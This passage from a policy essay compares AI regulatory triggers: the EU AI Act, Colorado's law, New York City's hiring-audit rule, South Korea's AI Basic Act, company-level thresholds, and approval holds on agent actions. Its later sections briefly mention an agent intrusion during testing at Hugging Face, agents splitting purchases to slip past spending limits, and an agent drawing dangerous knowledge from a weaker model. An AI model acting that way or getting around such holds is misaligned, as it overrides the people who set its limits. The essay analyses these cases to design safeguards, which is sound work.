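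The summariser falls in between. If it lists each applicant's jobs and dates, the provider has a good case for calling it preparatory. If it picks out strengths and weaknesses, it evaluates personal aspects of the applicant and probably counts as profiling. Colorado's law draws the line in about the same place, but on different grounds.

The provider first assesses its own system. It must write down this assessment before selling the system and show it to the authorities if they ask. It must also register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration to reduce paperwork, but the Council and Parliament kept it when they amended the Act in 2026. An authority can fine the provider if it later finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

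Registration is worth keeping because it records every company that openly uses the exemption. It does not help with a company that says its product was never on the list, since that company has nothing to register.

### Chatbots whose terms forbid the decision

Many recruiters don't need a hiring tool at all. They can paste 40 CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five. Its developer never sold it for hiring, and Colorado's law contains an exclusion for such products. The exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give them information, make recommendations or generate other content, on two conditions:

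1. Nobody markets, configures, contracts for or intends the technology to be used in a consequential decision.
2. An acceptable use policy prohibits using the generated content in one.

The wording comes almost unchanged from a draft by the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026). Mondaq's *Understanding The Colorado AI Act* describes a similar exclusion in the repealed 2024 act, which depended on terms that prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. Legislators thus replaced a condition about what the model produces with one about how people use it, and the developer usually cannot see that use.

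A developer could meet the second condition by adding one sentence to its terms, and the law does not require it to check whether anybody complies. Existing terms may not meet it, however. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment "without human review". Read literally, this does not meet the condition in Colorado's law, because it allows an employer to use the model's answers as long as somebody reviews them.

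If a recruiter ignores the terms, the employer seems to be responsible. The first condition refers to use intended "by a person", who need not be the developer. On the most natural reading, an employer that intends to use a chatbot to choose applicants therefore cannot rely on the exclusion, and owes applicants the same notices and explanations as any other deployer. The Colorado General Assembly also provided that a deployer remains liable for discrimination when it uses a system in a way the developer did not intend.

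The developer, by contrast, faces very little legal risk. It owes documentation only for uses it marketed, configured or licensed. If it learns that customers use its product to make hiring decisions, it owes documentation for that use only if the use is in line with the intended and contracted uses. A ban in its terms therefore protects it even when it knows that customers break the ban. It is also not liable for discrimination that results from an unintended use.

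It is reasonable to hold the employer responsible, since it chose to use the chatbot and benefits from it. But the applicant may learn less than they would from an employer that bought a proper hiring tool. An employer must name the sources and types of data behind a decision only to the extent that the developer gives it the necessary information, and here the developer does not have to provide any. The employer may not even know what its recruiter did.

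The position of a firm that builds a hiring product on another developer's language model is better defined. An example in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required such a firm to obtain the model developer's documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it on to customers. If the developer has forbidden the use and written no documentation for it, the firm may have nothing to pass on.

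Article 25 of the AI Act puts a heavier burden on the user, because anyone who repurposes a system for a high-risk use becomes its provider. The rule also applies to general-purpose systems, so the employer with the chatbot would have to write technical documentation, set up risk management and have the system assessed for conformity, even though it cannot inspect the model.

The original provider normally has to help the new one with information and technical access. But it does not have to do this either if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. With such a sentence in the terms of use, the employer still has the duties but not the help it would need to fulfil them.

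It is also unclear when a purpose has changed. An employer that builds a permanent CV-ranking service on a chatbot has surely changed it. A recruiter who asks a chatbot for an opinion on two finalists, or a teacher who grades essays with one, may only have used a general tool for one of its many purposes. A strict reading would turn thousands of ordinary users who have never heard of the Act into providers, but a lenient one would let employers do with a chatbot what they could not do with a dedicated product. Authorities could catch most of the harm without pursuing occasional users if they applied the strict reading only to regular or organised use. However, the Act does not specify how regular the use must be.

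### The missing audits in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race every year, and must publish the audit and notify applicants.

New York City's law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar techniques and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city interpreted the quoted phrase to mean that the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other factors, including a human's. An employer that gives equal weight to a tool's score and an interviewer's would fall outside the law under the second condition, because the tool's score does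 not outweigh the interviewer's. Colorado's August draft used the same arrangement as an example of what an employer would have to disclose to a rejected applicant.

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits as a job seeker might. In *Null Compliance* (2024), they describe how the students searched the websites of 391 employers, as well as the employers' pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked employers to correct mistakes. The results were:

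| Group | Employers | Audit published | Notice published |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Nobody can tell whether the 95% of these employers without a published audit broke the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its recruiters have enough influence to put the tool outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden the audit where the students didn't find it. Some employers may have paid for an audit and kept it private because the results looked bad.

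The public data are consistent with very different compliance rates. If 5% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, about 20 needed an audit and nearly all of them published one. If 40% did, about 156 needed one and only 12% complied.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Another published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool. These answers suggest that employers' own readings of the law explain many of the missing audits, though 26 replies are too few to say how many. The sample also came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

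The published audits may give too favourable a picture as well. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, and American employers usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market produce ratios below that figure, and some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

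An employer may have good financial reasons to keep quiet. The city's fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation. But a published audit with bad results could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Later research found more audits, but not a large number. Metaxa (2025) and co-authors tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116.

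The city's own checks found even less. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the reasons included problems handling complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance. The city department looked at 32 companies and found one problem, according to AI Audits USA, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

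Those 17 are only possible violations, for the same reason that the students' missing audits were not proof. The department has since promised to look for violations more actively. To confirm one, it would have to find out how much weight the employer gives its tool, which it will rarely be able to learn from the company's website.

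## Using both thresholds together, and regulating the company or the action instead

The company that trained the language model inside a hiring tool usually knows even less than New York's inspectors about how an employer uses the tool. But the company can test the model for dangerous abilities before anybody buys it and keep thieves from copying it, and the employer can't do either. A law that uses both thresholds can give each company the duties it can carry out.

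### Which duty goes with which threshold

A model-level threshold suits testing for dangerous abilities, protecting a model from theft and reporting serious incidents, because these duties have to start before anyone knows what customers will do with the model. A thief can put a stolen model to any use, so protection that began only when a customer such as a hospital chose the model would come too late. The developer needs a way to report serious incidents from the start because the first one may happen during training.

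A requirement that a human decide makes sense only for a decision or action that somebody has picked out as important. Suppose a law required a person to approve every answer from any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and one such model gave a billion answers a day. At ten seconds each, approving them would take about 350,000 people working eight hours a day, and most of the answers would be about things like recipes and homework.

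Some duties should not fall on the model's developer alone. A developer cannot test whether a model ranks nurses fairly, because the result depends on the CVs, the instructions and the cut-off, which other companies choose. The rules on the decision should therefore require that test. Both the model rules and the decision rules should require incident reporting, since the deployer is usually the first to notice when a product in use goes wrong.

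A law could also require a named executive to approve each new model before its release. The human approval would still be tied to an identified decision, the decision to release the model.

Some model-level duties can be enforced through the companies that use the model. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. They would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. If the government suspended a registration because of a newly discovered danger, buyers would have to stop using the model. Suspension would be a powerful tool, but it would also stop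 harmless products built on the same model.

A law with two thresholds can cover systems that cross either one, or only those that cross both. If crossing the compute line or being on the domain list is enough, the law covers seven of the eight invented systems discussed earlier and about 92% of the expected harm. It misses only the video feed for teenagers, a high-consequence system, but three of the seven it covers are false alarms. If a system must meet both conditions, the law covers none of the eight.

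Matching the duties to the threshold a system crosses makes those false alarms less burdensome. Applicants to the evening class would be entitled to an explanation, but nobody would have to test the admissions tool for knowledge of chemical weapons.

### A general-purpose model inside a high-risk system

Under the EU's AI Act, crossing either threshold creates legal duties, and one product can cross both. If the CV-sorting firm builds its tool on a model trained with 10^26 operations, the model's developer has the duties for systemic risk and the firm has the duties for a high-risk system. The firm cannot fulfil all of its duties alone, because it has to describe the tool's limits and it did not make the tool's main component.

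The Act therefore requires the developer to give the firm documentation and keep it up to date. As Meyers and colleagues explain, the documents must let the firm understand what the model can and cannot do and meet its own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
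- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to build the model into a system
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

Some of this information is useful for hiring. The firm can use the maximum input size, for instance, to check whether the model can read 40 long CVs at once. But the list does not include error rates for different groups of people, which the firm most needs to check whether its rankings are fair. The firm could argue that the general duty to explain the model's limitations covers these error rates, but it will more likely have to measure them itself.

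The firm must also have a written agreement with each supplier of components in a high-risk system, specifying the information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. This could fill the gaps in the documentation, although a firm with ten employees will not find it easy to negotiate with one of the largest AI developers. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, which would help.

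Developers of open models do not have to supply the documentation unless the model has systemic risk. Suppliers of open general-purpose models still need a written agreement, although suppliers of other free and open-source components do not. It is hard to see how a firm that downloads one of DeepSeek's distilled models would get this agreement, since it may never have any contact with DeepSeek.

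After the tool goes on sale, an employer that discovers a serious incident must report it to both the tool's provider and the authorities. But Meyers and colleagues find no duty for the provider and the model's developer to share such reports with each other if the model is below the threshold for systemic risk. A fault in the model could therefore be found in one hiring tool while other firms kept selling tools with the same fault. Meyers and colleagues recommend a shared system for incident reports across industries, with protection for trade secrets. That seems better than classifying more models as having systemic risk just so that their developers hear about faults.

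### South Korea's two categories

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also has a category for each kind of threshold. High-impact AI covers systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, such as recruitment and loan screening. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a provider of high-impact AI must have plans for managing risks and explaining the AI, protect users, assign people to supervise the system, and keep records for five years.

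Under the implementing decree, an AI system falls into the compute-based category only if it meets the threshold of 10^26 operations, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. Its provider must then report to the government on how it has identified, assessed and reduced the system's risks. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall into both categories, in which case both sets of duties apply.

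Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that when the law took effect, officials believed no model anywhere met the criteria for the compute-based category. Yet according to Maldonado, Grok 3 had passed 10^26 operations almost a year earlier. Either the officials doubted that figure or they thought the model failed another condition. The extra conditions reduce false alarms, but the one about fundamental rights requires somebody to predict a model's effects before the duties begin, which compute thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

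Officials also thought that no domestic service counted as high-impact. Jie describes this category as fully automated systems, which would let an employer take its system out of the category by adding a recruiter. It is uncertain whether the law works that way. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reports on a November seminar where the lawyer Kang Ji-won discussed cases in which staff consult an AI's score. Someone must then determine how much the score influenced the result, and Kang wants clearer criteria for doing so.

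Kang's other example is a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The Act's duties fall on businesses that provide AI or services based on it, so the bank could argue that they don't apply because it provides loans and uses the AI only internally. It would then not even have to tell applicants about the AI. Kang does not claim that this argument would succeed, but wants the law to rule it out. It is also unclear whether the duties cover an employer that buys a hiring tool, because the Act excludes "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service.

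These rules have barely been tested. The government promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Amendments in 2026 do not appear to have changed the compute threshold. They dealt with other matters, including public procurement (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026) and the sharing of training data.

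### Making the company the trigger

Both of South Korea's categories depend on classifying a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would classify the company instead. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and suggest a law could instead count only spending on compute.

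Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini could outperform many leading models at programming and mathematics, but was almost certainly below the threshold in California's SB 1047. A law that covered OpenAI as a company would have included both models without anyone counting the operations used to train them.

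Some dangers also do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, which a foreign government then uses to build a powerful model. Or a company might have a very capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but the agent could use the weaker model to get the knowledge it lacks. Similarly, dozens of small models working in parallel may each be below a compute threshold that they would exceed together.

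A company-level trigger also avoids discouraging developers from looking for dangerous abilities. They have a reason not to look if finding one is what starts their duties. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer has the duties whatever it finds, and could report at regular intervals on what it has found in any of its models. It would not matter whether an update created a new model, which the Commission's one-third rule is meant to settle. Ball had already argued elsewhere that such rules should cover models a firm uses only internally.

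A large developer therefore can't use distillation or fine-tuning to avoid the rules. If it trains a huge teacher model, never releases it and sells only a small student, the rules cover both. But they don't apply when a smaller company uses either technique. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3 at about $5.6 million, less than 1% of the sample threshold. That figure leaves out earlier research, staff and buying chips, so DeepSeek's total spending was certainly higher. Still, a company that only fine-tunes somebody else's open model could spend very little and produce something dangerous.

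Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise this weakness. They would still want to regulate the largest developers if models well behind the most advanced ones could help people make biological weapons, but they concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else. Strict rules on possessing and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure, which is sensible but puts no duty on the small firm.

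A developer could also try to split itself up. Three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million would all fall below $1 billion, although together they spend $1.2 billion. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. I am less confident about accounting. A company that buys $1 billion worth of chips could spread the cost over five years in its accounts and record only $200 million this year. The sample wording suggests that the full $1 billion counts this year, but a real law would have to specify which figure counts.

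The approach leaves out companies that use AI but don't develop it. A hospital, landlord or employer that spends nothing on AI research can still harm many people with software it bought. Ball and Ramakrishnan set aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and accept that some rules on uses may be justified. Their proposal is much more an alternative to compute thresholds than to lists of consequential decisions.

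Laws can also combine the two triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a mixed trigger that would cover a whole company once it had trained a single model above 10^26 operations, possibly with a minimum level of spending as well. California's SB 53 already does this in part through its revenue condition. A mixed trigger excludes small companies but still has the difficulties of counting compute.

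### Holding an agent's actions for approval

AI agents make it harder to say in advance which decisions matter. An agent with access to a company's bank account and files may take hundreds of small actions a day, few of them on any list of consequential decisions. Meyers and colleagues argue that agents don't fit neatly into either of the AI Act's main categories, and that much of the risk depends on how the deployer sets them up.

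One response is to apply the threshold to each action. The software around the agent lets ordinary actions through and holds costly or irreversible ones until a person approves them. This threshold is the same whichever model the agent uses and whether or not the action concerns a person.

Suppose a company lets an agent buy supplies and manage files. It could adopt this rule:

1. Hold any purchase that would bring the agent's unapproved spending over the past seven days above $1,000.
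2. Hold any purchase of more than $50 that the company cannot cancel for a full refund.
3. Hold any other action that nobody can undo, whatever it costs.

The table follows the agent through one week, in order.

| Proposed action | Can the company undo it? | Unapproved spending so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a refundable hotel room for $300 | Yes | $0 | Goes ahead |
| Buy a non-refundable flight for $300 | No | $300 | Held, because it is over $50 |
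| Buy non-returnable printer ink for $40 | No | $300 | Goes ahead |
| Buy a returnable laptop for $900 | Yes | $340 | Held, because the total would be $1,240 |
| Delete the only copy of a customer file | No | $340 | Held, because nobody can restore it |

The running total catches large actions split into small ones. An agent could place a $5,000 order as 50 returnable orders of $100, and a limit on each purchase would let them all through. Under this rule, the first ten go through and the software holds the eleventh. The splitting may not be deliberate, because agents routinely divide tasks into steps.

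The $50 limit still has the same weakness. The agent could make 22 non-refundable purchases of $45 before the weekly total stopped it, so a careful company would keep a separate total for those. It would also need one total for all its agents, because 20 agents with their own allowances could together spend $20,000 a week without asking anyone. A money limit also wouldn't stop an agent from sending 10,000 messages that are each harmless but together amount to a harassment campaign.

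Companies already use parts of such a rule. OpenAI trained Operator, an agent for using websites that it released in January 2025, to ask the user before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. This relies on the model to recognise which steps need approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets users sign an instruction in advance with conditions such as a maximum price, so that an agent can buy something while they are away. A limit is safer when a payment company checks it than when the agent is relied on to follow it. For the same reason, the agent should not decide whether its own action is reversible.

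Lawmakers have been less specific. At the seminar that 김 describes, Jeong Jun-hwa of South Korea's National Assembly Research Service said that the rules should separate actions that need a person's prior approval from those an agent may take alone. Checking afterwards may be too late, he argued, while approving every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. A bill submitted in June 2026 would make businesses set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Letting each business choose its own limits leaves room for very different kinds of work, but a careless business could set them so high that the software never held an action for approval.

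Setting the thresholds too low can cause approval fatigue. People who see too many requests start to approve them without reading, and the hold then becomes another form of human review in name only. Anthropic described this problem among users of its programming agent in October 2025. It had begun confining the agent to a restricted part of the computer, where fewer actions needed approval, and reported 84% fewer requests in internal use. That figure doesn't show whether people caught more mistakes.

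Asking a reviewer to approve fewer actions can improve safety, though. In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A tired reviewer who sees all 1,000 notices 30% of the harmful ones and stops three. If the software instead holds only the 100 actions it rates riskiest, and these include eight of the harmful ones, the reviewer has more time for each and notices 80% of the eight, stopping 6.4 on average. The two harmful actions that weren't held go ahead without anyone seeing them, so the approach works only if the software identifies risky actions well and doesn't let the worst ones through.

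### Three hard cases under a combined regime

A law could combine all these triggers. Developers would have duties, from training onward, for any model above 10^25 operations. Companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research would have duties for everything they develop. Anyone who uses AI for a listed decision would have to tell the people concerned and offer a human review. Agents would need approval before taking costly or irreversible actions. The table applies this law to three systems that narrower rules handled poorly.

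| Case | Model threshold | Company threshold | Decision threshold | Hold on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model used for hiring advice | Not covered | Covered only if the developer is large | Employer covered | No effect |
| Agent in a developer's internal test | Covered if the model is large enough | Covered if the developer is large | Not covered | Applies to actions outside the test |
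| Small scoring model used nationwide | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the decision is on the list | No effect |

In the hiring case, a recruiter asks a general chatbot which of two finalists to choose. The chatbot runs on a distilled model trained with 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and its terms forbid such use. The employer owes the applicants a notice and a review, but they will probably get neither if the recruiter doesn't mention the chatbot. Nothing stops the advice from reaching the recruiter, because it is only text. If a large company made the model, its duties as a developer do little for the rejected finalist. The law formally covers this case, but it will mostly go unenforced when the use is occasional and unrecorded. Neither the developer nor the employer has to test whether the model's advice is fair.

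Combining the thresholds helps most with an agent in an internal test. The EU's exclusion for research before a model goes on the market would not apply, because the duties begin with training. The company threshold would also cover how the developer runs its tests. A hold at the edge of the test environment could have stopped an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, if the agent could not get around it. Inside that environment, testers would still let the agent act freely, since they could not measure its skill at attacking computers if a person had to approve every step. A small developer testing an agent built on a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations would fall below both the model and company thresholds. It would still have to hold the agent's actions, but nobody would check its security.

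The nationwide scoring model could be a simple formula, like the health-care risk score, and come from a modest-sized company. Only the decision threshold would then cover it, and only if the decision is on the list. Even then, explanations and reviews for individual patients would probably not reveal a bias like the one Obermeyer and his colleagues found. Neither threshold would cover a score used for a decision that isn't on the list, such as whether to grant a public permit.

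Legislators could add a number to the decision threshold, so that any listed use affecting more than 100,000 people a year would need an annual comparison of errors between groups. They would have to count people across all the organizations using the same software. If 200 hospitals each scored 50,000 patients a year with it, no single hospital would reach the limit, although the software would have scored ten million people. The vendor would therefore have to add up its customers' figures and arrange the comparison, using medical records that only the hospitals hold.
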